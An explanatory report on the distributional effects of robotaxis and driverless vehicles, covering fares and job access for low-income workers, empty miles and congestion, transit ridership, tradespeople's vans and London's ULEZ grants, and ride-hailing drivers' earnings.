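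The gains for workers without cars varied widely. Hyland and Ahmed think this is because some live near good transit and have chosen not to own a car, while others can't afford one and live where bus service is poor. Robotaxis would help the second group far more if companies served their neighborhoods.

*Equity Implications of Robo-Taxis on Job Accessibility* (Hyland and Ahmed, 2023) also found that neighborhood averages gave the wrong answer about how gains vary with income. Suppose a richer neighborhood has 80 high-income workers who each gain $500 and 20 low-income workers who each gain $800, for an average of $560. A poorer one has 20 high-income workers who each gain $200 and 80 low-income workers who each gain $500, for an average of $440. The richer neighborhood gains more, but across both neighborhoods low-income workers gain $560 on average and high-income workers $440. A map of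 service areas can mislead in the same way, because poor people also live in rich neighborhoods.

These results depend on cheap rides. Hyland and Ahmed's brief gives no fare, but they assume that removing the driver makes robotaxis much cheaper than Uber or Lyft. They found that low-income workers were the most sensitive to changes in travel time and cost, which is why those workers gained the most. For the same reason, they would be the first to stop riding if fares stayed high.

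The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. Its report *Steering Autonomous Vehicles Toward Equity* (Alcala Kovalski, Freemark and colleagues, 2023) modeled access to jobs and public amenities in Atlanta and Los Angeles. In most scenarios, robotaxis meaningfully improved access only if they charged less than half the usual fare of human-driven services. Even at the most optimistic prices, people with low incomes were unlikely to be able to afford the extra trips.

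The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the logsum includes the value of occasional rides, while the Urban Institute asked what people could afford. A worker who takes a robotaxi twice a month, after the last bus, may value those rides highly and still be unable to pay for ten a week.

### A Los Angeles simulation with $4 rides

Rodier, Kaddoura and Chai (2022), in *How Can Automated Vehicles Increase Access to Marginalized Populations*, simulated robotaxis in the Westside Cities area of Los Angeles County. Each simulated person repeatedly tried different routes, departure times and ways of traveling until the average result stopped improving. Solo rides had a minimum fare of $4 and a distance charge of $0.55 a mile. Rides shared by up to four people had a minimum fare of $2 and a distance charge of $0.15 a mile.

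Rodier, Chai and Kaddoura then made public transport free in their simulation, and finally added a tax that raised the cost of driving a private car from 16 to 32 cents per mile. The table shows how each step changed the benefits people got from travel, according to *Simulating the Effects of Shared Automated Vehicles and Benefits to Low-Income Communities*.

| Household income | Robotaxis only | Robotaxis and free transit | Robotaxis, free transit and mileage tax |
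|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All households | +6% | +6% | 0% |
| Middle and high | +5% | +5% | +2% |
| Low | +11% | +11% | −15% |
| Very low | +22% | +31% | −27% |
| Extremely low | +394% | +1,139% | −1,028% |

The effects in the bottom row are probably less dramatic than they look. The brief gives no dollar amounts, and even an increase from $1 to $5 would be 400 percent. The direction of the changes is more informative than their size. Cheap robotaxis helped the poorest most, free transit helped them further, and a tax on driving more than offset their gains, because many poor people in Los Angeles drive.

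The fares in this simulation are far below current ones. Households in the lowest income fifth that have no vehicle spend about $800 a year on all their transport. The table shows how many five-mile rides $800 would buy at the simulated and Austin fares, and how many average-priced rides it would buy at the other two.

| Fare | Price per ride | Rides for $800 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared ride in the simulation | $2.00 | 400 |
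| Solo ride in the simulation | $4.00 | 200 |
| Half the average Uber fare in the Bay Area, winter 2025–26 | $8.74 | 91 |
| Tesla in Austin, March 2026 | $10.00 | 80 |
| Average Waymo fare in the Bay Area, winter 2025–26 | $19.69 | 40 |

Inflation since the project ended in 2020 would raise the $4 fare only to about $5. Tesla's Austin fare was twice that, and Waymo's average was nearly four times that. Tesla's average Bay Area fare of $8.17 was less than half of Uber's, the level at which the Urban Institute began to see real gains, but Tesla was still paying safety drivers and probably losing money on each ride. The simulation is therefore better read as a forecast for a much cheaper service than as a description of Waymo's effect on poor people in Los Angeles today.

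The benefits may also take a long time to arrive. In *Distributional equity impacts of automated vehicles*, Chen, Stuart and colleagues (2024) simulated private and shared driverless cars together in Florida's Tampa Bay region under five scenarios. Inequality fell substantially only once driverless cars were very common. Access became more even, but affordability became slightly less even, and the results for disadvantaged groups were mixed.

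### What changes when the company sets the fares

Researchers who assume a $4 fare ignore the company's incentive to charge more. Gao and Li (2023) modeled San Francisco in *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network*. In their model, a robotaxi company sets prices to maximize profit, and a transit agency sets fares and timetables to attract as many riders as its budget allows. Passengers with different incomes choose between a robotaxi, transit and a combination of the two. Gao and Li look for an equilibrium, in which neither the company nor the agency can do better by changing only its own plans.

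Access improved overall, but inequality grew between neighborhoods and between income groups. The company concentrated its cars where demand was high, and richer passengers got most of the benefit while poorer ones still depended on transit.

Inequality in access can grow even when everyone's access improves. Gao and Li measured inequality with the Theil index, which is zero when everybody has the same access and rises as the gaps widen. If one person can reach 50,000 jobs and another 150,000, the index is 0.13. If robotaxis raise these numbers to 60,000 and 240,000, both people can reach more jobs, but the index rises to 0.19. Someone who cares mainly about the poorest person's access might welcome that change. It would be harder to defend if the transit the poorer person relies on got worse.

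The results look better for poorer areas when a public planner controls the service. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (Ng, Raymer and colleagues, 2025) models a redesign of Greater Chicago's transit network in which shared driverless vehicles take people to stations or directly to their destinations. The researchers compared how many jobs people could reach within 45 or 60 minutes by transit and by car.

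In the Chicago model, the gap between transit and driving generally narrowed, especially in parts of the city and suburbs with poor transit. The model's planner either minimized the combined costs of travelers and operators or gave priority to low-income areas. A transit agency might use the technology this way, but Waymo probably wouldn't do so unprompted, because a company that keeps its own profits has no such reason to send cars where few people can pay.

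Service can also vary within a service area. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used taxi records to simulate fleets of driverless vehicles in Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco. Trips starting in some zones had consistently longer delays than trips of similar length starting elsewhere, and the differences grew as traffic increased. The researchers had no income data, so the zones with longer delays may not be the poorer ones. In the simulations, regularly rerouting the most delayed vehicles reduced both the average delay and the gaps between zones.

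Outlying areas don't always get the worst service. In another Chicago model, from *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (Wang, Zhang and Ma, 2026), owners could rent their private driverless cars to a taxi platform when they weren't using them. Empty cars gathered where demand was high, but some outlying areas still had good service because fewer passengers there competed for a ride.

### Empty miles and traffic

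Robotaxis also affect people who never use them, partly through the miles they drive empty. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim analyzed the monthly figures that Waymo reported to California's utilities commission from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles. They carried passengers for 53.6 percent of those miles and drove the other 40 million or so empty.

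The reports divide miles driven into three parts: waiting or moving around before a request, driving to a pickup, and carrying a passenger. As the fleet grew, a car was more often nearby, so driving to pickups made up a steadily smaller share of the miles. The share spent waiting or repositioning showed no clear trend. Empty driving per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8, but the share of miles with a passenger leveled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025, then fell to about 52 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

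Uber and Lyft cars have a similar problem. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that they drive more than 40 percent of their miles without a paying passenger. Transport writer David Zipper told Streetsblog California that people in the industry had promised much lower figures for robotaxis (*Driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as normal taxis*, 2026).

How much traffic a robotaxi ride adds depends on what the passenger would otherwise have done. Over the whole period, Waymo cars drove an average of 3.4 miles with a passenger and 2.9 miles without one per trip. The table assumes that an Uber drives 42 percent of its miles without a passenger and that the bus would run with or without this passenger.

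| What the robotaxi ride replaces | Extra miles of traffic |
|---|---:|
| An Uber or Lyft ride | 0.5 |
| A drive in the passenger's own car | 2.9 |
| A bus ride, a walk or no trip at all | 6.3 |

Waymo drove about 33 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, only roughly one in every 2,400 miles driven in the state. But its cars concentrate in busy districts, where an extra vehicle causes the most delay. If a lane lets one vehicle through every two seconds and 300 are queuing, a robotaxi that joins the front of the queue delays the rest by a total of ten minutes. A bus in that queue with 40 people on board loses two seconds, or 80 seconds of passengers' time in total.

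Future congestion could fall heavily on people who still drive conventional cars. Martin and Fairweather (2019), in *The Potential Distributional Impacts of Automated Vehicle Technologies*, looked at the years when only some commuters have driverless vehicles. They assumed that richer people would switch first, as they had with adaptive cruise control, and that traffic would grow as some of them gave up transit.

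On this reasoning, the risk to lower-income commuters is greatest in cities where the roads are already crowded, many high-income commuters take transit and many low-income ones drive. Washington, San Francisco and Chicago had the largest potential losses for lower-income commuters. Austin would see little change because its likely early adopters already drive. In New York, few low-income people commute by car, so the delays would mainly affect middle- and upper-middle-income drivers.

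The Los Angeles simulation gives some reason to doubt that congestion would become severe. With robotaxis, total driving rose by about 20 percent, but average speeds fell by only 2 percent. That result applies to one part of Los Angeles, and a downtown where traffic is already close to a standstill could fare much worse.

### Riders and money lost to transit

Transit use fell by about half in the same simulation once robotaxis arrived. That drop is more of a concern if rides cost $2 or $4 than at current prices, since few bus passengers will switch to a service that costs almost $20.

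Evidence on how Uber and Lyft affect transit ridership is mixed. Gao and Li summarize one study that found Uber increased ridership at the average transit agency by 5 percent after two years, probably because it helped people reach stations. Another linked ride-hailing services to a net fall in ridership of about 10 percent. A third found that 45 to 50 percent of individual ride-hailing trips replaced transit, while about 2 percent complemented it.

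These findings can be used to estimate how many riders Waymo could be taking from public transport now. Waymo provides roughly 357,000 rides a week in California, or about 500,000 passenger trips at Abdelhalim's average of 1.4 passengers per ride. Los Angeles Metro and San Francisco's Muni, the two cities' main transit systems, together carry roughly 9 million passengers a week. Even if half of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have used one of them, the two systems would be losing less than 3 percent of their ridership.

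Even a small loss of riders can lead to worse bus service. A route might cost $1 million a year to run and collect $200,000 in fares. If a tenth of its passengers leave, the agency loses $20,000 but saves almost nothing, because the bus still has to run. It might cut 2 percent of the service to make up the loss, and the longer waits could drive away more passengers. The remaining passengers are likely to be people who can't afford a robotaxi.

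### Could robotaxis replace the bus?

In *The “Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete” Argument*, Jarrett Walker (2026) argues against letting transit decline, mainly because dense cities don't have room for everybody to travel by car, with or without a human driver. Long suburban trips have the same problem, because too many cars end up on the same freeways.

Waymo's own averages support him. Suppose a city lane can carry 700 cars an hour. If all of them were robotaxis and 54 percent carried passengers, with an average of 1.4 each, the lane would move about 530 people an hour. Forty buses an hour with 40 passengers each would move 1,600.

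Walker also says that driverless cars are available only in certain cities, and that small towns and rural areas will probably get them last, although isolated people there could benefit most. He doubts that fares will fall far enough for people on low incomes, citing an Electrek estimate that a Tesla robotaxi in New York might cost $0.66 a mile, compared with $0.34 for the city's transit. He warns against "elite projection", his term for fortunate people treating their own experience as a guide to what everyone needs. For example, someone who can easily pay $20 may not notice that many bus passengers can't.

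The argument for robotaxis over buses is strongest where buses carry few passengers. If a bus costs $180 an hour to run and picks up five people an hour, each ride costs $36. A $20 robotaxi ride would be cheaper and would take the passenger door to door. The bus is cheaper once it picks up more than nine people an hour, or more than 18 if a robotaxi ride costs $10. Walker acknowledges that the argument appeals to suburban residents who mostly see empty buses go by.

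An agency could reasonably replace a few very quiet bus routes on this basis, provided passengers kept paying the bus fare, but this is no reason to close busy ones. Driverless technology could also make buses cheaper to run, since drivers' pay is a large part of their running costs.

Robotaxis could instead bring more people to transit. Waymo's *How autonomous driving could progress mobility equity* argues that they can carry passengers between their homes and stations, and give underserved neighborhoods new travel options. The company's $2.85 transit credit may persuade some existing Waymo riders to take a train for part of a long trip, but it won't do much for somebody who now walks to the station.

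### Making companies serve poorer areas

Governments can require robotaxi companies to serve places they would otherwise avoid. *AVs can do more than just serve people*, a 2026 opinion piece in Streetsblog SF, argues that driverless vehicles should fill the gaps where transit agencies are cutting routes.

A service obligation usually costs somebody money. Suppose a company gives 1,000 rides a day and must provide 100 of them in outlying areas for $10 each, when each costs the company $15. It loses $500 a day on those rides. If it recovers all of this from its other 900 passengers, they each pay 56 cents more. With today's riders, that would mostly move money from better-off people to poorer ones. But if passengers could easily switch to Uber, the company would have to absorb more of the loss and might decide not to enter the city.

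Gao and Li tested a minimum level of service in their San Francisco model. The minimum narrowed the gap between neighborhoods but widened the gap between income groups, probably because only the better-off residents of newly served areas can afford to ride. A rule about where cars must operate should therefore be combined with lower fares for people who need them.

New York's experience with taxis shows that a more convenient competitor can undo such measures. In 2013, the city began licensing green taxis that could pick up passengers on the street only outside the center of Manhattan, in areas that yellow taxis had largely ignored. The green taxis gave more than 50,000 rides a day in 2015, so there was demand for them. Ridership has since fallen by more than 90 percent as passengers moved to Uber and Lyft.

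In Gao and Li's model, taxing rides to pay for better transit improved access for low-income households in underserved areas. In some conditions, it also increased transit ridership while narrowing both gaps. The mileage tax in the Los Angeles simulation instead fell on everyone who drove a private car. San Francisco has taxed app-based rides since 2020, at 3.25 percent for most solo trips, and uses the money for transit and street safety. That rate comes to about 64 cents on an average Waymo fare.

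Lower transit fares can also help people quickly, without new vehicles or an app. In a 2019 experiment in Boston, MIT researchers gave some low-income residents half-price fares. Those residents took about 30 percent more transit trips than those who paid full price, including more trips to health care and social services.

Subsidizing taxi rides can help where buses are scarce, but each extra ride adds to the cost, whereas a half-empty bus can carry another passenger for almost nothing. The town of Innisfil, Ontario, began paying part of its residents' Uber fares in 2017 instead of starting a bus service. Residents took so many rides that in 2019 the town raised fares by a dollar and limited each person to 30 subsidized rides a month.

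Robotaxis have begun to appear in public services of this kind. In 2025, Waymo and the transit software company Via agreed to add driverless cars to Chandler Flex, an on-demand service in Arizona where most adults paid $2 a ride. That fare is close to those in the Los Angeles simulation because taxpayers cover the rest of the cost.

Doing the same nationally would be expensive at current prices. About 8 million households in the lowest income fifth have no vehicle, and giving each of them $20 a week for rides would cost about $8.3 billion a year. At Waymo's average fare, $20 would pay for one ride a week, enough to get to a clinic but not back. If rides cost $4, it would pay for five.

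## Tradespeople who work from vans and pickups

A robotaxi can take a plumber to a customer's house, but it can't carry a week's stock of pipe and fittings and wait outside all morning. Researchers have written little about what driverless vehicles would mean for the trades, so the best starting point is how tradespeople use their vehicles now.

### What a work van does all day

An electrician's van carries cable, ladders, test meters and drawers of small parts, including spares for unexpected faults. It stays parked outside the job so the electrician can keep going back to it. Some days it also tows a generator or a small digger. The route can change at any moment because a customer has lost power or a job needs a part that isn't in the van.

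About 2 million British vans, or 54 percent, were used mainly to carry equipment, tools or materials, according to the Department for Transport's *Final Van Statistics* (2021). The estimate is based on questionnaires completed in 2019–20 by the keepers of 19,900 vans. This group includes people outside the building trades, such as telephone engineers. An older survey of private van owners linked 41 percent of van mileage to construction work, according to Commercial Motor's *Dff*.

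| | Vans carrying tools or materials | Delivery vans | All vans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of vans | 54% | 16% | 100% |
| Share of van mileage | 61% | 24% | 100% |
| Average miles per year | 15,500 | 21,200 | 13,200 |
| Average stops per day | 5 | 18 | 9 |

Britain has more vans now. The Independent has since quoted a count of 4.56 million, compared with 4.1 million in 2019.

In the United States, many tradespeople drive pickups instead. The *2021 Vehicle Inventory and Use Survey* covers pickups, minivans, SUVs and heavier trucks, so its overall totals, unlike the British figures for vans alone, include family SUVs as well as work trucks.

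The Department for Transport did not count sole traders separately. About 20 percent of business vans, or 420,000, were their keeper's only van. Private individuals kept about 400,000 more that were used mainly to carry tools, and many of these keepers were presumably self-employed. So perhaps 800,000 vans belonged to people working alone or nearly alone, although some of the one-van businesses will have been delivery drivers or small companies with staff.

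Tradespeople who buy new vans would get driverless technology much earlier than those who buy old ones. On the department's figures, about a third of the vans that carried tools were up to three years old, and about a quarter were more than ten years old. Businesses had bought 57 percent of their vans new. Private keepers had bought 82 percent of theirs second-hand, and more than half of their vans were over ten years old. An electrical contractor that replaces its vans every few years could have driverless ones soon after they go on sale, while a self-employed electrician with a 12-year-old van would wait about as long as a household that buys old cars.

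### Why a hired ride is a poor substitute

A tradesperson who replaced a van with five robotaxi rides a day, 220 days a year, would spend $11,000 a year at Tesla's $10 fare for a five-mile trip in Austin, or about $21,700 at Waymo's average Bay Area fare. If loading and unloading took ten minutes each per ride, five rides would also add 100 minutes to the day.

Tradespeople also travel when robotaxis are busiest. According to the Department for Transport, 78 percent of vans that carry tools are regularly on the road between 7 and 10 a.m., and 70 percent between 4 and 7 p.m. A plumber who had to wait a long time for a ride at 7:30 a.m. could be late for every job that day.

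For some tradespeople, though, a hired ride could work. Although the average is five stops, 53 percent of business vans typically make one stop and then return to base. A carpenter who spends three months on one building site with a locked tool store needs only two rides a day. At $10 each, those would cost $4,400 a year, about as much as running an old car. The site would have to be inside a service area, but large new housing developments are often on the edge of town.

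### What 330 hours a year are worth

A tradesperson who drives 90 minutes a day, 220 days a year, spends 330 hours a year at the wheel. This is a reasonable estimate for someone who works close to home, since British business vans that stay within 15 miles of their base cover 9,200 miles a year, which takes about 330 hours at 28 miles an hour. The average van carrying tools covers 15,500 miles a year, so many tradespeople drive for longer.

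The value of those hours depends on what the tradesperson can do with them. In the table, an hour of paid work is worth $30, roughly the median wage of American electricians and plumbers in 2024, and an hour of paperwork or rest is worth an assumed $10.

| Use of the time | Value per hour | Value per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paid work | $30 | $9,900 |
| Paperwork or rest | $10 | $3,300 |
| Nothing useful | $0 | $0 |

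The paid-work figure is close to an upper limit, because tradespeople can't do hands-on work, such as rewiring a kitchen, in a moving van. An electrician could price a job, order parts or talk a customer through a fault by video, but few have 330 hours a year of such work that customers will pay for. Driverless vans also don't shorten journeys, so they don't make room in the day for an extra job.

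Doing paperwork on the road is more realistic. A tradesperson who spends four hours a week on invoices and quotes could do all 176 hours while travelling and free up their evenings. If that time is worth $15 an hour and the remaining 154 hours on the road, spent resting, are worth $5 an hour, the total is about $3,400, close to the middle row of the table.

Even this may be optimistic, because much of the time comes in short pieces. In 2004, British company vans covered 32 percent of their distance on trips between home and work and another 24 percent on trips between jobs, according to Commercial Motor's *A van's gotta do what a van's gotta do*. Ninety minutes spread over five trips averages 18 minutes a trip, which is long enough to send an invoice but not to sleep. A tradesperson who wouldn't use that time gains little except a less tiring day.

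No driverless work van has a retail price to compare with these gains, but the prices of other products suggest a range. At the low end, a $5,000 kit and its software would cost $2,188 a year over five years, the same as for a car. At the high end, $20,000 of equipment (Waymo's upper target for its own hardware) and a $299 monthly fee like the Cybercab's would cost $7,588 a year.

The cheap version is worth buying if an hour without driving is worth more than $6.63, and the expensive one only if it is worth more than $22.99. Someone who uses the time for paperwork and rest would gain about $1,100 a year from the cheap version and lose about $4,300 on the expensive one. The Cybercab fee includes routine maintenance, which would offset part of that loss.

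A self-employed plumber whose van drives itself keeps the value of the freed travel time. When an employee is already paid for travel, the employer benefits if it assigns paperwork for the trip; otherwise the employee gets free time. When two people share a van, only the driver's time is freed, since the passenger can already do paperwork. Customers could also get part of the benefit if competition between tradespeople lowers call-out fees.

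### Errands and workers without a license

A van that can travel empty could fetch a missing valve while the plumber keeps working. Today the plumber has to stop and get it. If this happens once a week and each trip takes 45 minutes, the van would save 33 hours over 44 weeks, worth $990 at $30 an hour. Unlike time spent riding in the van, these hours are free for paid work.

However, the van would take the plumber's tools and stock with it, so the plumber would first have to unload whatever the job needed. Somebody at the supplier would also have to put the valve in the van. An unattended van full of tools might attract thieves, especially if it stops whenever a person stands in front of it. A courier who charged $20 a trip would do the same errands for $880 a year without moving the van. Tradespeople might therefore gain more from driverless deliveries by the supplier than from owning a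 driverless van.

A driverless van could drop an electrician outside an apartment building and park elsewhere, but the electrician would have to call it back to get a forgotten tool. The van would also add miles of empty driving to streets that are already busy.

The gain could be larger for firms with workers who can't drive. If a colleague spends 30 minutes a day taking an apprentice to and from jobs, a driverless van would free 110 hours of the colleague's time a year, worth $3,300. An experienced plumber who had lost their driver's license could keep working alone. But two people working at different houses would still each need a van and a set of tools.

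### What tradespeople can buy

The products now on sale are driver-assistance systems, and pickups have more of this technology than the driverless market would suggest. GM added hands-free towing to its Super Cruise system a few years ago and now offers it on many models (Quinn, 2026, *Every GM Model That Offers Hands-Free Towing In 2026*). Ford is adding hands-free towing to its best-selling pickup, the F-150, for the 2027 model year (Compton, 2026, *Ford unveils 2027 F-150 with hands-free towing, first-ever Carhartt edition*). The feature comes with version 1.4 of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free highway system (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*).

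The cheapest option for a single buyer will probably be the Ford Fathom, a midsize electric pickup due in 2027 at $28,350. Every Fathom will have the hardware for the next version of BlueCruise, which Ford designed to drive from on-ramp to off-ramp on approved highways, according to Lichtenberg's *‘The price is really the point’* (2026). Ford hasn't set a price for the system in the Fathom, but it charges $495 a year for BlueCruise today. At that price, the truck and five years of the software would cost about $32,400, including the delivery charge.

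A tradesperson who spends 20 of their 90 minutes of daily driving on divided highways would use the system about 73 hours a year, at a cost of $6.75 an hour. They would still have to watch the road and couldn't do paperwork. The British survey suggests that many would use it even less. Only 21 percent of vans are on motorways at least four days a week and 39 percent are on other divided highways, compared with 67 percent on local or rural roads.

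Perez reports in *Ford's $29,000 Fathom Will Have Hands-Free Driving* that Ford eventually wants the Fathom to drive hands-free on ordinary streets, but that this will need extra sensors. Ford has given no date or price for the upgrade. A tradesperson who buys a Fathom in 2027 hoping to use it this way would be taking the same kind of risk as Tesla's early FSD buyers.

Ford's "eyes-off" system, planned for 2028 on the Fathom's platform, would matter more to tradespeople because they could do paperwork while traveling on some highways. Adoption may be slow. Sammy Omari, who runs driver assistance at Ford, told Lichtenberg that the average Ford truck buyer is 55 and that these customers are slower than buyers elsewhere to let a vehicle drive itself.

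Driverless vans have mostly been for fleets. Waymo's Ojai van carries passengers, and Volkswagen developed the driverless version of its ID. Buzz van for companies that run passenger services. Gatik, an American company, uses driverless box trucks to move goods for retailers on short, fixed routes. It can study those routes in advance, whereas a plumber often doesn't know the next address until a customer calls.

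### Trailers, ladders and farm tracks

Hands-free towing works on highways with clear lanes, which is the easier part of pulling a trailer. At the job, the driver often has to reverse the trailer through a gate. In reverse, a trailer swings the opposite way from the truck's steering, and small errors grow until it folds against the truck. The trailer also blocks the truck's rear cameras and sensors. Software without a driver to help would need to know the length, width and weight of each trailer, including one rented that morning.

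Roof racks cause a simpler problem because Waymo puts its main laser sensor on the roof, where plumbers carry ladders and pipe. Even with sensors mounted lower down, a long ladder can stick out in front of a camera. The software also has to account for the load's added height before the van enters a parking garage.

A van's load affects its stopping distance. A British van might weigh 2.1 tonnes empty and can weigh up to 3.5 tonnes fully loaded. In a gentle stop from 30 miles an hour, the empty van might need about 100 feet, and the full one would need about 165 feet with the same braking force. Software can correct for this by measuring how quickly the van slows and braking harder, but it has to leave enough room from the start, and it can't easily tell whether somebody has strapped down a stack of copper pipe.

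Many work vehicles also change shape after they leave the factory. Ford sells its electric Transit City as a bare chassis with a cab, and other firms add bodies for deliveries, trades and city services (Salisbury, 2026, *Ford Pro unveils Transit City chassis cab for urban fleets*). A tipping bed and a tall box would need different sensor positions and separate testing.

Some of the places where tradespeople work may be hard for driverless vehicles to navigate. A new housing development may have unmapped streets and a worker directing vehicles around a trench. Waymo's vehicles have already had trouble with construction zones on freeways, where the layout is much simpler. A farm may have an unpaved track with no lane markings and a gate that somebody has to open.

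A service area would restrict a tradesperson more than a commuter, because a tradesperson visits several new addresses each day. If 90 percent of a plumber's jobs are inside the area and the plumber visits five a day, all five will be inside it on 59 percent of days. On the other days, the plumber would have to turn down work or drive. Most tradespeople would therefore want a van that also has a steering wheel and pedals, and anyone without a license could only take jobs inside the area. Distance is also a problem, because 60 percent of British business vans go more than 15 miles from base on a typical day.

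### London's charge on older vans

London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) has already made some working vans too expensive for tradespeople to keep. Drivers of older, more polluting vehicles pay £12.50 for each day they drive in the zone, which began in central London in 2019 and expanded to every London borough on August 29, 2023. To avoid the charge, diesel vans generally have to meet the emissions standard that became compulsory for new vans by September 2016.

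A tradesperson who drives an older van in the zone 220 days a year pays £2,750. Actual spending seems to be lower on average. Stanbrook (2026), in *Clean AirZone Charges Cost Van Drivers Almost £800 Per Year*, reported a Peugeot survey in which London van drivers spent almost £1,200 a year on clean-air charges and penalties, equal to about 95 days of charges. Peugeot sells new vans, so it has an interest in making old ones look expensive.

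The rule affected a larger share of vans than cars. Just before the expansion, 90 percent of cars seen in outer London on an average day met the standard, compared with nearly 80 percent of vans, according to the Mayor of London (2023).

#### Who took the van grants

The city offered grants to people who scrapped an older vehicle, donated it or had it converted to meet the standard. The van scheme was open to sole traders, charities and businesses with fewer than 50 employees, as long as they had a registered address in London (Transport for London). A plumber who lived just outside the boundary and worked in London every day would have paid the charge but would not have qualified for a grant.

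The grant for scrapping a van was £7,000, or £9,500 if the owner replaced it with an electric one, according to GB News' *Ulez scrappage scheme failing to support electric vehicles*. The £7,000 grant equals 560 days of Ulez charges, or about two and a half working years. IPSE, an association for self-employed people, pointed out that most sole traders would still have to add their own money.

Transport for London's *Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) scrappage scheme key statistics* (2024) shows who applied for van and minibus grants between January 2023 and September 2024.

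| Applicant | Applications | Approved | Share approved | Average grant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sole traders | 37,901 | 8,961 | 24% | £6,478 |
| Businesses with up to 10 employees | 14,647 | 5,646 | 39% | £6,328 |
| Other small businesses | 9,877 | 3,335 | 34% | £6,799 |
| Charities | 827 | 236 | 29% | £7,341 |

Sole traders made 60 percent of the applications and received about half of the grants. About three-quarters of their applications were unsuccessful, but the share of sole traders who got nothing may be smaller, because some people probably applied more than once. The car and van schemes together received nearly 141,000 applications from just over 76,000 applicants, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor hails success of London-wide ULEZ scrappage scheme* (2025). Businesses with a few employees had more success per application, perhaps because they had better records or more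 time for the forms.

At least one refusal was the city's fault. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Transport for London (24 021 232)* describes how the transport agency turned down a van owner because of unpaid penalty charges, under an internal rule missing from the scheme's published terms.

Of the 18,178 grants approved, 94 percent were for scrapping or donating an old van without the extra money for an electric one. Only 389 were for converting a van and 388 for replacing one with an electric van, about 2 percent each. Converting an engine's exhaust system is simpler than making a van driverless, so this suggests that tradespeople may not convert old vans in large numbers. The extra £2,500 for going electric was also too little to persuade many people to buy a more expensive van.

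The city had to raise its budget for cars and vans from £110 million to £160 million in August 2023, and to £210 million early in 2024. It also opened the van scheme to larger small businesses and increased the grants by between £1,000 and £2,000. Vans and minibuses made up a third of approvals but accounted for £118 million, or 63 percent of the money.

#### What happened to small traders

There is little evidence on how the zone affected small traders' incomes. Freelance Informer's *ULEZ expansion* covered a report in which Fix Radio, a station for tradespeople, argued that the policy raised their costs and deterred them from taking work in London. The article appeared while the grant fund was still £110 million, so it was too early to show the effect of the expansion to outer London.

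In the city's own survey, 37 percent of respondents thought their grant was unreasonable, according to the Mayor of London's *EIR* (2025), a reply to an information request. The respondents included car owners, whose grants were much smaller, so the share among tradespeople may be higher or lower.

By mid-2025, 97.1 percent of vehicles seen driving in London met the standard, up from 91.6 percent in June 2023. The scheme had removed or upgraded 17,964 vans. This is good evidence that most drivers managed to switch, but it doesn't show that all of them could afford to. A plumber who gave up London customers or retired early instead of switching would no longer be counted, which would raise the percentage.

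#### How a limit on human driving would differ

A charge for human driving in a city center would put tradespeople in a similar position. They would have to choose, by a deadline, between paying every day and replacing a van that still worked. The cost would again fall most heavily on sole traders with old vans, many of whom would need help to replace them. London's experience suggests that a government should make the grants large enough from the start and the application simple enough for someone who works alone.

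But Londoners could solve the problem with an ordinary used van. By August 2023, dealers had been selling compliant vans for at least seven years, and a newer diesel van could do the same work as the old one, including towing a trailer and driving down a farm track. A driverless van that couldn't do those things would leave its owner with less work, even if a grant covered the whole price.

Far more people would also need to switch vehicles. Nearly four in five vans in outer London already met the emissions standard before the charge began there, whereas almost no work vans are driverless. If Britain offered £7,000 for each of the roughly 2 million vans that carry tools, the grants would cost about £14 billion, nearly 120 times what London committed to vans and minibuses.

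A government could avoid much of this by waiting. London began charging older vans across the whole city about seven years after every new van had to meet the emissions standard. A government that did the same for driverless vans would start the seven years only when every new van could drive itself, even with a ladder on the roof and a trailer behind it.

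## Ride-hailing drivers and truckers who own their vehicles

A plumber whose van drives itself can still earn money from plumbing, but Uber and Lyft drivers are paid to drive. So are owner-operators, truckers who own their trucks and work as small businesses. If driverless vehicles replace these drivers, they can lose their income while they still owe money on the vehicles they bought to earn it.

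### How robotaxis affect a driver's pay

Suppose 1,000 drivers in a city share 2,000 rides an hour. Each driver gives two rides an hour at $12.50 each and makes $25 before car costs. Robotaxis then take 200 of those hourly rides. The drivers spend more time waiting, average 1.8 rides an hour and make $22.50. If Uber and Lyft also cut fares by 5 percent to win passengers back, and take the whole cut from drivers' pay, they make about $21.40 an hour.

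Some drivers will then leave, probably starting with those who can find other work. If fares haven't changed, the remaining drivers will earn $25 an hour again once 100 have left. Hourly pay figures would then show no harm, even though 100 people had given up the work.

A growing market can protect human drivers' work. If people order 10 percent more rides in total, robotaxis can carry the extra 200 without taking any from human drivers. Something similar happened when Uber entered the taxi business. Fortune (2017) reported an Oxford analysis that found Uber's arrival increased employment for both waged and self-employed drivers, although waged taxi drivers' earnings fell by as much as 10 percent. But every extra Uber ride needed a human driver, whereas a robotaxi company can meet new demand by buying more cars.

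Where robotaxis and human drivers share an app, the platform also decides who gets the best trips. It pays human drivers for each ride, but it makes more money from a robotaxi it has already bought by keeping it busy. *Uber's Conundrum*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes a simulation by Castro, Gao and Martin based on 1.1 million midday trips in New York from January 2020. When the simulated platform gave robotaxis priority, drivers earned less, and some quit before enough robotaxis had been added to replace them. With 13,000 human drivers, 93 percent of people who requested a ride got one, compared with 84 percent when there were 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers.

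A platform that wants to avoid losing passengers therefore has a reason to keep sending good trips to human drivers, but only until it has enough robotaxis. In the simulation, the platform eventually stopped using human drivers.

Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers. This fits Waymo's figures. A Waymo car gives about 125 rides a week, which would take a human driver around 62 hours at two rides an hour. That is about as much work as four people do driving 16 hours a week each, or 1.6 people driving 40.

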